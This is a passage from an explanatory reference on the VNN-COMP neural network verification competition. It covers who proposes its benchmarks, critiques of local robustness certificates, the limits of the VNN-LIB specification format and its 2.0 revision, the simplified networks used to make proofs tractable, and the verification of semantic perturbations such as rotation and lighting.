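| NN4Sys (with Northeastern University) | databases and video streaming | regular | regular | 194 |
| CIFAR100 | image classification | regular | regular | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | image classification | regular | regular | 200 |
| SoundnessBench | planted counterexamples | regular | regular | 60 |
| ViT | image classification with transformers | extended | regular | 200 |
| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a drone controller | extended | regular | 80 |
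| Yolo | object detection | extended | regular | 72 |

The seven benchmarks have 1,006 instances, 30% of the regular track in 2026. Other teams that competed in 2026 proposed or created at least six more benchmarks. Researchers at Stony Brook University, which entered nnenum and Vibecheck, proposed cGAN, LinearizeNN and VGGNet16. The CORA team proposed the CORA benchmark, and the George Mason University group that developed the verifier NeuralSAT proposed ReLUSplitter. Konstantin Kaulen, who entered the deliberately simple tool SuperSimple, created Challenging Certified Training.

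Organisers and competitors also overlap. Six of the nine people who signed the 2026 report were on teams that competed that year, although none was on the winning team.

This arrangement gives teams a reason to propose problems that suit their own tools. The ViT benchmark is a plausible example. It tests transformers, networks that contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and its proposers say they developed it from their own research on such functions. It first appeared in 2023, the year the α,β-CROWN team extended its branch-and-bound method from ReLU networks to more general ones. An innocent explanation is also possible, because researchers who have just learned to solve a new type of problem are often the first who can tell which versions are neither trivial nor hopeless.

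TLL Verify Bench is a clearer case of a benchmark that matched its proposer's tool, but it did little to help that tool. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed it to compare general verifiers with methods designed for TLL networks. He was also on the team of FastBATLLNN, a fast verifier that handles only those networks. FastBATLLNN came ninth of eleven in 2022 and last of seven in 2023 because it could score points on only one benchmark. It has not competed since, but the benchmark is still in the regular track.

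The α,β-CROWN team's success doesn't depend on its own proposals either. It scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in 2026. Even if it lost all 56 missing points on benchmarks that others proposed, it earned about 97% of the points available on those benchmarks. Self-interested selection is therefore a poor explanation for who wins. It could still affect which problems the field works on, since a benchmark that no team finds interesting or manageable is unlikely to get half of the votes.

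### Outside proposers and the newest benchmarks

Seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came from people who have not entered a tool under their own team's name since at least 2022. These seven include the largest benchmark, safeNLP, and have 1,468 instances in total, about as many as the 13 benchmarks from current competitors (1,465). The two groups of proposers are not completely separate, as one of MetaRoom's five proposers co-led the α,β-CROWN team in 2023.

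The outsiders' reasons are often practical. Collins Aerospace wanted to bring the research community closer to the aerospace industry by offering a realistic use of neural networks in future aircraft systems. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed ml4acopf to find out whether a network's predictions for a power grid break the grid's physical limits by more than an acceptable amount. The safeNLP group wanted sentence classifiers related to safety, because earlier work had mostly used film reviews. It chose requests for medical advice and questions about whether a chatbot is human.

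Not all such proposals lasted. In 2022 two employees of the car maker Chongqing Changan Automobile proposed Carvana UNet, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to a car. They argued that automated driving depends more on tasks like this than on classifying whole images. Carvana UNet counted towards the scores only in 2022, while the Collins Aerospace benchmark has been in every edition from that year on.

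The five benchmarks new in 2026 are the strongest sign that the vote favours familiar problems. Challenging Certified Training, a set of ordinary local robustness queries for image classifiers, went into the regular track. The other four went into the extended track: two variants of ACAS Xu, one benchmark on adaptive cruise control and one called Smart Turn Multimodal. All four exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the specification format, which can express conditions that the old one could not.

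The teams may have preferred the kind of problem they knew. VNN-LIB 2.0 was also new in 2026, and a team has little reason to vote for a benchmark its tool can't yet read. Only six of the 13 tools appear in the extended track's ranking. The organisers aim to move fully to VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027. If most tools support the format by then and these four benchmarks still fail to win half of the votes, lack of tool support will no longer be a good explanation.

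## What does a robustness proof around a test image tell us?

About two thirds of the instances in the competition's 2026 regular track concern inputs close to a single image or sentence from a dataset. Researchers evaluate a verifier by counting the instances it solves and a network by counting the images it is provably robust around. Critics have argued that such proofs are done around too few inputs, cover too small a region around each, use the wrong measure of closeness and do little for security. Nearly all of this criticism concerns the use of these proofs to evaluate networks.

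### From a sample to all images

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, write that the ultimate goal is a robust classifier that gives the correct answer for every real-life image of every category, and for every perturbation of each image. Verifiers check only a finite set of given images, so they don't cover images that nobody has taken yet.

The usual summary of such a set is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated ε. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, treat the 10,000 MNIST test images as a random sample from a larger population of handwritten digits. Seen this way, certified accuracy is an estimate with a margin of error. For a share p measured on n randomly drawn images, the 95% margin is approximately

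1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 100, this gives 9.6 percentage points, so the share in the whole population probably lies between 50% and 70%. With 10,000 images the margin shrinks to about one point. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a defence of this line of research, point to Hoeffding's inequality for the same purpose. It holds exactly for any sample size and any true share, and its margins are somewhat wider:

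| Images tested | Approximate 95% margin at 60% certified accuracy | 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | ±13.6 points |
| 200 | ±6.8 points | ±9.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | ±4.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±1.4 points |

The CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks have 200 instances each, so the results would have a wide margin of error even if the proposers had picked the images purely at random. Some benchmarks are not random samples. Challenging Certified Training, for example, includes instances that its creator chose because a leading verifier had failed on them, so the share of these instances that a tool solves does not estimate its success rate on any population of images.

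Even if a verifier proves robustness around all 100 images in a random sample, up to 3% of other images could still lack this property, at the same 95% confidence. For a perfect score on a random sample of 10,000 images, the limit is 0.03%, or about one image in 3,300.

These margins apply only to inputs from the same source as the test set. Mu and Lim remark that MNIST, taken strictly, represents the handwriting of American employees and high school students. Fijalkow and Gupta's experiments show how much a change of source can matter. Three of their classifiers, trained on the standard MNIST images, scored about 99.8% on the test set but about 93% on artificial digits from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted images. These scores measure ordinary accuracy rather than robustness, and some generated digits may have been illegible to people too. Still, the drop is far larger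 than sampling error could explain with 10,000 images.

Mangal and colleagues prove that, for inputs that resemble the test set, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's accuracy under every attack that changes each image by at most ε. If an image counts towards certified accuracy, the network labels it correctly and gives the same label however an attacker alters it within that limit. That label is still correct as long as the alteration hasn't changed what the image shows. So the network is right on at least these images, and perhaps on others for which the verifier found no proof.

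A certified accuracy of 60% on 10,000 random images therefore means an accuracy of at least about 59% against any such attacker, even one using a method not yet invented. As Mu and Lim explain, the share of images that survive a known attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack might break more of them.

This largely answers the objection about finite sets, at least for average performance. The result also requires that the attacker stay within ε and that no change within ε alter the correct label.

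### How close together real images are

The regions in these proofs are tiny compared with the gaps between real images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* illustrates this with an MNIST image of a one. The closest of the 6,000 training images of ones is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5294, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network misclassifies an altered version of the image at a distance of only 0.2, so no verifier can prove robustness at a radius large enough to reach the nearest training image. The same paper reports that balls of radius 0.2, which it gives as the largest in the competition, cover no MNIST test images.

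The gaps are so large partly because ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel that changes most. Handwritten strokes in MNIST are nearly white on a black background, so moving a stroke one pixel to the left changes some pixel by a large part of the full brightness range, although a person would hardly notice. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the distance from every MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, and most images were much further from their nearest neighbours.

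Larger balls wouldn't solve the problem, even for an ideal network. At a radius of 0.5 or more, the ball around every MNIST image contains the same uniform mid-grey picture, since every brightness between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. The network can give that picture only one label, so it can't be robust at this radius around both a one and a seven that it classifies correctly. A ball large enough to reach the nearest other image of a one, at a distance of 0.5294, would also contain the grey picture.

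*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* concludes that the limitation comes from the specification, not the verifiers, and proposes regions based on the network's neuron activations instead. That conclusion is right if the purpose is to describe what the digit 1 looks like. But local robustness was designed only to test whether small disturbances to a given image change the network's answer. Whether the network also recognises a 1 written by another person is a question of ordinary accuracy, which researchers can measure without a verifier.

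Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen take a position between these two. They treat robustness in the balls around a test set as an estimate of robustness on all relevant inputs. This estimate guarantees nothing about other balls, but it helps designers compare two networks. Such comparisons need some care with the radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, point out that a radius means little without knowledge of the dataset, because all the other samples or none may lie within the same distance of an image.

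### When the correct label changes inside the ball

A proof of local robustness shows that the network's label stays the same, which is desirable only if the correct label does too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether the correct label stays the same for MNIST. They took random test images and, for each one, had a program search for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. The program then used that image to alter the original without exceeding a set radius. They also made some alterations by hand. They counted an alteration as successful if more than 70% of the people who looked at it agreed on a new digit.

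At ε = 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the images and the manual method on 26%. At ε = 0.4, these rates rose to 37% and 88%. On unaltered images, people never switched to a different digit.

Tramèr and colleagues then examined a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. Its labels matched the human labels on only 60% of the images altered by the program and 12% of those altered by hand. These figures are close to the shares of images on which the alterations had failed to create a new digit (63% and 12%), as expected for a network whose output almost never changes. The proofs were correct, but if a ball around a three contains an image that people read as a five, proving that the network classifies everything in the ball as a three also proves that it misclassifies the five.

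The result also shows why the second condition in Mangal and colleagues' theorem matters. If the condition held here, 87% would be a lower bound on the network's accuracy under any alteration within 0.4, and 12% would be impossible. Mangal and colleagues consider the condition mild. They assume that real images with different labels are at least 2ε apart, cite evidence that standard datasets have such gaps, and argue that a correct labelling can then be constant within each ball. But gaps between the images in a dataset don't guarantee this, because people also give clear labels to images outside the dataset, such as the altered MNIST threes that they read as fives.

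A smaller ε avoids these errors but leaves out large, harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues give an example with photographs, using ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple produced a distance of 19, and so did adding a pattern of random noise. Any radius that includes all noise of that size also includes the pineapple image.

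A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could classify a new image without error by giving it the label of the nearest known example. Mangal and colleagues agree that nobody can write down a general definition of similar meaning. They add that using a second network to judge similarity wouldn't help, because an attacker could try to fool both networks at once.

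The two papers draw different conclusions from this shared premise. Tramèr and colleagues argue that pushing for ever more robustness within a ball can do harm, while Mangal and colleagues treat robustness within a ball as a minimum requirement for any safe classifier. They can both be right, depending on the radius. The evidence of changed labels comes from radii of ε = 0.3 and 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only image task on which anyone had made networks robust at substantial radii. The main radius in König's study of eight verifiers was 0.012, or about three of the 255 steps between black and white. A change that small can't plausibly turn a 3 into a 5.

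Small radii do not entirely avoid this problem. Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks robust only to changes below 0.1 were more likely than ordinary networks to miss a real change of digit. This finding concerns how training for robustness affects a network, and a proof at a small radius is still meaningful. But it suggests that developers should not aim only to increase certified accuracy.

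### Certificates for wrong answers

Security researchers often call a proof of local robustness at one input a certificate, and many papers describe its radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues object that the radius is only a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. In academic tests the correct label of the starting image is known, so the two descriptions are equivalent. A deployed system doesn't have the correct label, and it may receive an image that someone has already altered.

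The small two-input classifier from the start of this reference shows how an attacked input can receive a valid certificate for the wrong class. The classifier assigns the point (0.5, 0.5) to class A. An attacker who can change each input by 0.2 moves the point to (0.7, 0.3), where the classifier predicts B. Suppose the system now checks whether B is robust at ε = 0.08. Within that distance, the point most favourable to A is (0.62, 0.38), where the margin is 1 − 0.96 − 0.1 = −0.06. This is still negative, so the classifier predicts B throughout the ball and the certificate is valid.

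Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate alone doesn't show whether an input is correctly classified, misclassified or already attacked. Mangal and colleagues prove that if a system answers only when it can certify the input it received, no certified input is an adversarial example. These results are compatible because the proof assumes that the attacker moved the original input by at most ε, in which case the original and received inputs get the same label. In the example, the attacker moved the point by 0.2, but the certificate covered only 0.08. The guarantee holds only against attackers who stay within the radius the defender chose, and it doesn't correct errors that the network makes without an attack.

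An attacker may also make a change that is small under a different distance measure from the one the certificate uses. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ certificate at ε = 0.1 covers changing every pixel by 0.1, an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, but not changing a single pixel by 0.2, an ℓ2 distance of only 0.2. Cullen and colleagues derive general limits for any pair of distance measures, and note that rotations and shifts of the image usually fall outside all of these limits.

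Documented attacks that use physical objects tend to change the pixels they cover by a large amount and leave the rest alone. Mangal and colleagues list eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and patches that make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. They acknowledge that others have long questioned the standard model of an attacker, including Gilmer and colleagues in a 2018 paper on the rules of adversarial-example research. Mangal and colleagues consider the model too weak, because real attackers have no reason to stay within a ball, and also too strong, because changing every pixel at will requires complete control over the input.

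Mangal and colleagues answer that work on simple balls is a foundation for the rest. For instance, researchers can describe a rotation by its angle and bound that angle as they would a pixel value. Mangal and colleagues also cite findings that training for robustness within a ball sometimes improves robustness to other changes. This is a good argument for continuing the research, but a developer worried about stickers on road signs still needs a proof, or at least a test, that covers stickers.

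Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may make security worse. An attacker who can see them learns where adversarial examples cannot be, and can search elsewhere. They propose showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also fear that users will drop other precautions because of the word "guarantee", and they use the phrase "security theater" for protection that is more apparent than real.

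They grant the objection that partial protection is better than none, but think complacency is likely to cancel out the benefit. They support this prediction about people's behavior mainly by analogy with privacy technology, where companies have had reasons to use formal guarantees as advertising. Their paper calls for research on how users understand certificates. Until someone does that research, the mathematical part of their case is much firmer than the psychological part.

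### Evidence of safety or a test for solvers

The best argument for local robustness is that a counterexample at a small radius is strong evidence of a defect in the network. If a network changes its answer when each pixel changes by three brightness steps or less, it must be relying on something unrelated to the task, because no person would consider the difference relevant. Mangal and colleagues regard this as a flaw in what the network has learned, whether or not anyone exploits it. A proof at that radius shows only that this particular defect is absent near one image.

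Local robustness is also an unusually clear property. Someone has to choose the image, the distance measure and the radius ε, but after that there is nothing left to interpret. The aircraft rules, by contrast, still needed expert judgement after Reluplex had found counterexamples.

It is less certain how much robustness contributes to the safety of a whole system. Mangal and colleagues describe this question as relatively unexplored, but they cite work on camera-based control systems in which more accurate networks led to stronger safety guarantees. In that work, networks trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate at the points where they were locally robust.

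Even this defence only partly supports the kind of proof the competition rewards. Mangal and colleagues believe that certificates are useful mainly when combined with certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove. Fast, approximate methods then work well enough to check inputs while the system is running. Complete verifiers applied to a finished network are usually too slow for this. Citing the 2021 competition, they note that the best complete verifiers could need up to five minutes per instance to settle 80% of instances for one small image network. They call research that deals only with finished networks "overly narrow".

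Most of the objections matter much less when the goal is to compare solvers. Whether a network's label is constant within a ball is a mathematical question with one right answer, regardless of how people would read the images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* criticizes local balls as specifications but calls them a fair and effective testbed. Cullen and colleagues likewise praise VNN-COMP for comparing success rates and running times in a controlled setting. They want similar comparisons of other approaches, such as randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and certifies the average prediction.

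The requirements for testing solvers and for supporting a safety claim can conflict. A good solver test needs a mixture of easy and hard instances, and researchers often choose ε to get one, as Wu and colleagues did for their taxiway networks. A safety claim needs a radius that reflects the disturbances the system will meet, a random sample of the inputs it will receive, and some reason to believe that the correct label is constant within each ball. The MNIST network with 87% certified accuracy at ε = 0.4 is useful for testing solvers but doesn't support a safety claim. A verifier that proves those instances correctly deserves full credit, even though many of its proofs also establish that the network will misread a digit.

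## How far did tools and formats decide what was specified?

When researchers choose a radius to give a solver test a good mix of easy and hard instances, the tool has a mild influence on the specification. It is also partly true that researchers studied local robustness and small networks mainly because their verifiers could solve such problems and their file format could express them. Tractability explains the small networks and small input regions better than it explains the choice to study robustness.

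### Why boxes and linear conditions are convenient

Once a verifier has enclosed the unstable ReLUs between straight lines, it has a lower bound on the margin of the form c·x + d, where c is a list of coefficients. Over a box with midpoint μ that extends ε in every direction, the smallest value of this bound is

c·μ + d − ε(|c1| + |c2| + … + |cn|)

For the small classifier at (0.5, 0.5), the bound −x1 + 3x2 − 4ε − 0.1 gives 0.9 − 4ε − 4ε, or 0.9 − 8ε. This takes a few arithmetic operations per input. If the verifier splits the range of one input, it can use the same formula on each of the two smaller boxes. A linear output condition is just as easy to handle. For example, "A scores higher than B" depends on the difference between two outputs, which the verifier can compute in one extra layer.

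Curved input sets are harder to verify. If the allowed inputs form a disc of radius ε instead of a square, the only change to the formula is that the sum of absolute values becomes the square root of the sum of squares. The exact minimum for the small classifier is now 0.9 − √34·ε, so the class is safe up to a radius of about 0.154 instead of 0.1125. But the formula no longer works after the verifier splits an input's range, because the resulting pieces are not discs. The simplest remedy is to verify a square drawn around the disc, but this fails at a radius of 0.13, where the disc is safe but the square contains a counterexample. For an image with 784 pixels, the corners of the enclosing box are 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

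Natural requirements can easily lead to curved sets of inputs. A rule for ACAS Xu might cover every situation in which two aircraft, on their present courses, would pass within 500 feet of each other. The distance between them at their closest point depends on sines and cosines of the angles, so no box describes these situations exactly.

A condition that links outputs to inputs can be much easier to prove if the verifier tracks how the outputs depend on the inputs. For example, a single ReLU, y = ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1, satisfies y ≤ x + 0.1 because y equals x on this range. Plain intervals can't prove this, since they allow y = 1 together with x = 0. A verifier that keeps y as a linear formula in x can prove it, because it computes that y − x is always 0.

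Properties that compare two runs of a network need two copies of it. If one copy has 20 unstable ReLUs, the number of cases to check grows, at worst, from about a million to about a trillion. The two inputs also have to satisfy a relation such as x′ ≥ x, which doesn't describe a box. One remedy is to treat the increase d = x′ − x as an input and compute x′ in an extra first layer. Then x and d range over a box, although x′ may go beyond its original range.

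### What NP-completeness explains

In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, where verifying means deciding whether some input satisfies given linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. NP-complete means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and that every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can be translated into this one. An algorithm that solved all instances quickly would therefore also solve many famous problems that have no known fast method.

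The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, uses the same kind of translation. It starts from logic puzzles in which every clause has the form "p or q or not r" and the task is to make all the clauses true at once. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. A clause can be written as

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network can compute ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all the clauses equal to 1 and all these extra terms equal to zero.

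This construction needs only a box of inputs and linear conditions on two outputs. The theorem therefore applies even to the simplest kind of specification, so it can't explain why researchers preferred that kind to others. It also doesn't separate robustness from properties that compare two runs, because two ReLU networks joined together are a larger ReLU network. It doesn't cover conditions with products or sines of variables, which may be harder.

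The theorem also concerns the worst case. In practice, the difficulty depends largely on how many ReLUs remain unstable, and a larger input region tends to leave more of them unstable. Reluplex's running time rises sharply at larger radii, which is consistent with this. Researchers who want solvable problems therefore have a reason to choose small regions or small networks, whatever the output condition. The competition's one benchmark on whole state spaces, cersyve, fits this pattern, since its networks have only two to six inputs and between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

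### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left out

VNN-COMP (2026) asks proposers for networks in ONNX and specifications in VNN-LIB, so a requirement that doesn't fit these formats can't enter the competition in its original form. According to *The CAISAR Platform*, the designers of VNN-LIB built it around the field's interest in local robustness. The paper summarises in one formula what version 1.0 can express: if every input of a single network is within fixed limits, then its outputs are within fixed limits and one chosen output is lower than certain others.

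Cordeiro and colleagues list requirements that the format couldn't express, including those that mention several networks, compare several runs of one network or refer to neurons in hidden layers. It also couldn't refer to a dataset, although most attempts to specify correctness depend on one. Even the specifications it allowed were awkward to write. A robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics filled a couple of thousand lines for a digit classifier.

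Published accounts disagree about what version 1.0 allowed. *The CAISAR Platform* describes specifications as lists of conditions that must all hold, but the 2025 competition rules printed by Kaulen and colleagues also allow alternatives. Ladner and colleagues say that version 1.0 lacked linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as its predecessor. The accounts probably differ because version 1.0 had no formal grammar and developers implemented incompatible variants of it. In practice, people proposing benchmarks were limited by what the participating tools supported.

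*The CAISAR Platform* gives two examples of properties that version 1.0 excludes. In one, a first network processes a slightly altered input and passes its output to a second network, which must still choose the right class. In the other, two networks with five inputs between 0 and 1 must never differ by more than 0.125 in their first output. For such properties, CAISAR, the program that the paper presents, edits the network files to build the extra calculations into a single larger network, then writes an ordinary query about that network. It can send these queries to nine unmodified verifiers, including winners of VNN-COMP.

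This is good evidence that the format, and not only the algorithms, kept some properties out of the benchmarks. The workaround has drawbacks. Roy and colleagues point out that a solver given a merged network can't reuse bounds from one copy for the other. An engineer also wouldn't install the merged file, so someone has to check that the merger was correct.

VNN-LIB 1.0 made it harder to move away from robustness, but it can't have caused the original focus. Most of the benchmark families in Shriver and colleagues' collection already used MNIST or CIFAR-10 by the time the competition adopted the format.

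*The CAISAR Platform* also offers an explanation unrelated to solving speed. For inputs such as images and text, it is often impractical or impossible to write down what a network should do, while local robustness is still well defined. However fast a verifier is, it can't check that a network recognises cats unless somebody has defined which arrays of pixels show a cat. This explains why robustness dominates for image classifiers, but not why researchers left out properties that are easy to state, such as the agreement of two networks.

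### A requirement moved into the network

LinearizeNN is an example of how proposers worked around the format. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University wanted to replace a complicated controller with a set of simple linear formulas, each valid in one region. The controller uses camera images to keep an aircraft on a taxiway. A second network generates those images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, so the two networks combined form a network f with only four inputs.

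For each region, they wanted to prove that the linear formula is accurate to within a stated margin:

A·x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U

Here A and b define the linear formula, and L and U are the lower and upper limits on its error. The permitted outputs depend on the input x, which they could not express in VNN-LIB. They therefore added a skip connection, a direct path that carries the four inputs unchanged to the end of the network, and a further linear layer. With both the inputs and f(x) available, that layer can calculate

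z = f(x) − A·x − b

and the specification only has to require that z lies between L and U, which are fixed numbers.

This change loses nothing mathematically, since a proof about z also proves the original requirement. But the coefficients A and b are now in the network file, so a reader of the specification alone can't tell what it requires. LinearizeNN, which has been in the competition since 2024, also shows that the format's limits didn't always stop a determined proposer.

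A similar problem arose with ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark, because VNN-LIB has no sines or cosines. The benchmark therefore includes the physical equations in a second part of the network, which computes how far a prediction violates them. This lets the format express the condition, but the verifier then has to bound the sines and cosines.

### Smaller networks or smaller input sets

Other proposers changed the network to make proofs feasible. The ViT benchmark uses vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. Its proposers, the α,β-CROWN team, reduced the networks to two and three layers because larger ones are hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales values using an average and a spread recalculated for every input, so the verifier has to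 bound a division by a changing quantity. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers once the network is trained, so it amounts to multiplication and addition.

The resulting networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The perturbation radius is 1/255, a single brightness step. The team also removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a simple verification method could already handle, so it was looking for problems slightly too hard for that method.

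The same team built the Yolo benchmark from YOLOv2, a network that finds and labels objects in a picture. For "simplicity of verification", the team replaced the backbone, the large part that extracts visual features, with a much smaller network. The resulting detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells, or 845 in total. The specification requires that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence after any allowed change to the image. The other 844 boxes may mark objects that aren't there, so a proof doesn't establish that the detector's overall output is right.

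VGGNet16 takes the opposite approach. Stanley Bak proposed it to increase the size of the networks that researchers analyse, and it uses all 138 million parameters of a well-known image classifier, around 2,000 times as many as the ViT networks have. Its specifications range from changes to all 150,528 input values down to a change in just one, where the allowed images form a short line segment in the input space. Proving such an instance is an achievement because the network is so large, but the proof gives almost no information about how the network responds to realistic disturbances.

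Some other benchmarks simplify the system around the network. For NN4Sys, one larger network replaced a tree of small database networks because verifiers did not conveniently support switching between the small ones. *NN4SysBench* reports that current tools overlook some characteristics of such networks.

These cases support the charge that researchers specify what is tractable to verify, and they do so more directly than the prevalence of robustness does, because the benchmarks' proposers give ease of verification as a reason. The benchmarks' names can also mislead, since a result on "ViT" or "Yolo" concerns a smaller, related network rather than the one engineers know by that name.

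### VNN-LIB 2.0 and the benchmarks that need it

Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the format on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list, in December 2025. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values in hidden layers. It can also mark one network as equal to another, meaning both declarations use the same file, or as isomorphic to it, meaning the two have the same structure but may have different weights. Roy and colleagues intend the first label for comparing two runs of one network and the second for comparing a network with a retrained or compressed version. Either label lets a solver reuse results about one network when it analyzes the other, which addresses the main drawback of merged networks.

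For example, an engineer might require that the ACAS Xu score for "clear of conflict" never gets worse when the intruder is further away and everything else stays the same. Lower scores are better in these networks, so the corresponding query asks for two inputs x and x′ such that

ρ′ ≥ ρ, all other inputs are equal, and y′ > y

where ρ is the distance and y the score for "clear of conflict". In version 2.0, the user declares the network twice, marks the second declaration as equal to the first and writes these conditions almost as they stand. LinearizeNN's condition no longer needs a skip connection either, since inputs and outputs may appear in the same formula. The new grammar still has no sines or cosines, so the power-grid benchmark has to keep its equations in the network.

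All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track came with specifications in both versions of the format, so none of them depends on the new version's features. Only the four new benchmarks in the extended track do, each with 50 instances and an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues nevertheless take the new version's wide adoption as a sign that the community wants to verify more complex properties.

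Ladner and colleagues don't describe these four, but the names and the features of the new format give a fairly good idea of what they contain:

| Benchmark | Networks | Probable content | Feature of VNN-LIB 2.0 it would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 31 | an output must not fall, or must not rise, as an input increases | two copies of one network |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | two networks with different weights must give similar outputs | two networks with the same structure |
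| Adaptive cruise control, non-linear | 1 | a driving rule with products of variables | non-linear conditions |
| Smart Turn Multimodal | 1 | stable predictions from sound and video | several inputs to one network |

The isomorphic benchmark has more networks than the original 45, possibly because it compares some of them with altered copies. A safe following distance is a likely source of non-linear conditions for cruise control, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The fourth benchmark shares its name with *Smart Turn Multimodal*, a network with about 20 million parameters that uses eight seconds of sound and about one second of video to predict whether a speaker has finished. If the benchmark uses this network, it needs the new format because the network takes two kinds of input.

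Developers adapted existing verifiers quickly. PyRAT's developers, for instance, extended their tool to handle several inputs and networks for the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN scored 600 out of 600 points in the extended track, so no other tool did better on any of the track's six benchmarks, including these four. Scores are relative to the best tool, so this doesn't show how many instances α,β-CROWN solved. Vibecheck, which its team wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in both tracks. If building a verifier now takes that much less work, programming effort is a weaker reason to avoid new kinds of specification.

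### Two explanations for the same choices

Starting with solvable problems is normal in research. A benchmark on which every tool times out can't show which method is better, and methods developed on small cases often become the basis for larger ones. The ViT proposers say they want to encourage methods for transformers, and the Yolo proposers call their benchmark a step towards verifying complex perception tasks. On this view, the simplifications are temporary and shouldn't be criticised, since early work is expected to be limited.

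The less favourable view is that the simplified problems became the goal. On this view, researchers improve their tools on problems that earlier tools made popular, and reviewers expect results on the same problems. Both views predict small networks and simple specifications in the early years, so we have to look at what happens after tools improve to distinguish between them.

The competition has added transformers, application rules and a more expressive format, which fits the favourable view. But the 2026 competition still used the small vision transformers from 2023, and the CIFAR100 benchmark kept only two of the four networks it had in 2022. A ViT benchmark with more layers and the original normalisation, or VGGNet16 instances in which realistic changes affect the whole image, would be convincing signs of progress.

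In a more direct test, engineers who have never used a verifier would write down what they need from a network. Researchers would then record which requirements fit a box and a linear condition, which need a merged network and which nobody can formalise. If most fit the old format, it did little harm. If many could have been verified with merged networks but rarely appeared in benchmarks, habit and convenience would explain their rarity better than mathematical difficulty. If most could not be formalised, the main obstacle would be writing specifications, and neither a faster verifier nor a richer file format would remove it.

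## Can a specification describe realistic changes to an input?

Some realistic changes to an input, such as rotating an image, follow a formula, so a specification can allow every rotation up to a limit. No formula exists for a change in the weather or a reworded sentence, so researchers use a neural network to determine which inputs the specification allows. In both cases, the proof is useful only to the extent that the allowed inputs match real ones, and the verifier doesn't check whether they do.

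### Rotation and lighting

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, describe a semantic change, such as a rotation or different lighting, by a function g that takes an image x and one or more parameters t and returns the changed image. The specification is then:

for every t in the allowed range: the network f gives g(x, t) the same label as x

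Rotation has one parameter, the angle, and a combined change of brightness and contrast has two. Ordinary pixel robustness is the special case with a separate parameter for every pixel.

Some changes hardly need a verifier because every case can be tested. An image can be shifted by whole pixels in only finitely many ways, and Mohapatra and colleagues tried them all in about a second. But a rotation angle can take infinitely many values, so even a million tests would leave some angles unchecked.

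The simplest way to give such a change to an existing verifier is to record the lowest and highest value of each pixel and allow every combination of values in between. For example, suppose a change in lighting makes both pixels of the small two-input classifier, starting at (0.5, 0.5), brighter or darker by the same amount t, up to 0.2. The difference x1 − x2 stays at zero, so the margin is 0.9 + 2t, which is always at least 0.5, and the class doesn't change. But each pixel ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and the box with those limits contains the counterexample (0.7, 0.3), which the lighting change can't produce because one pixel is brighter and the other darker.

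One remedy is to split the range of t into shorter pieces and draw a box for each. With four pieces, each box extends only 0.05 in every direction, and even plain intervals are enough to prove all four cases. Another is to make t the verifier's input and add a first layer that computes x1 = 0.5 + t and x2 = 0.5 + t. If the verifier keeps linear formulas in t, the two pixels then cancel out in x1 − x2, and it doesn't need to split the range.

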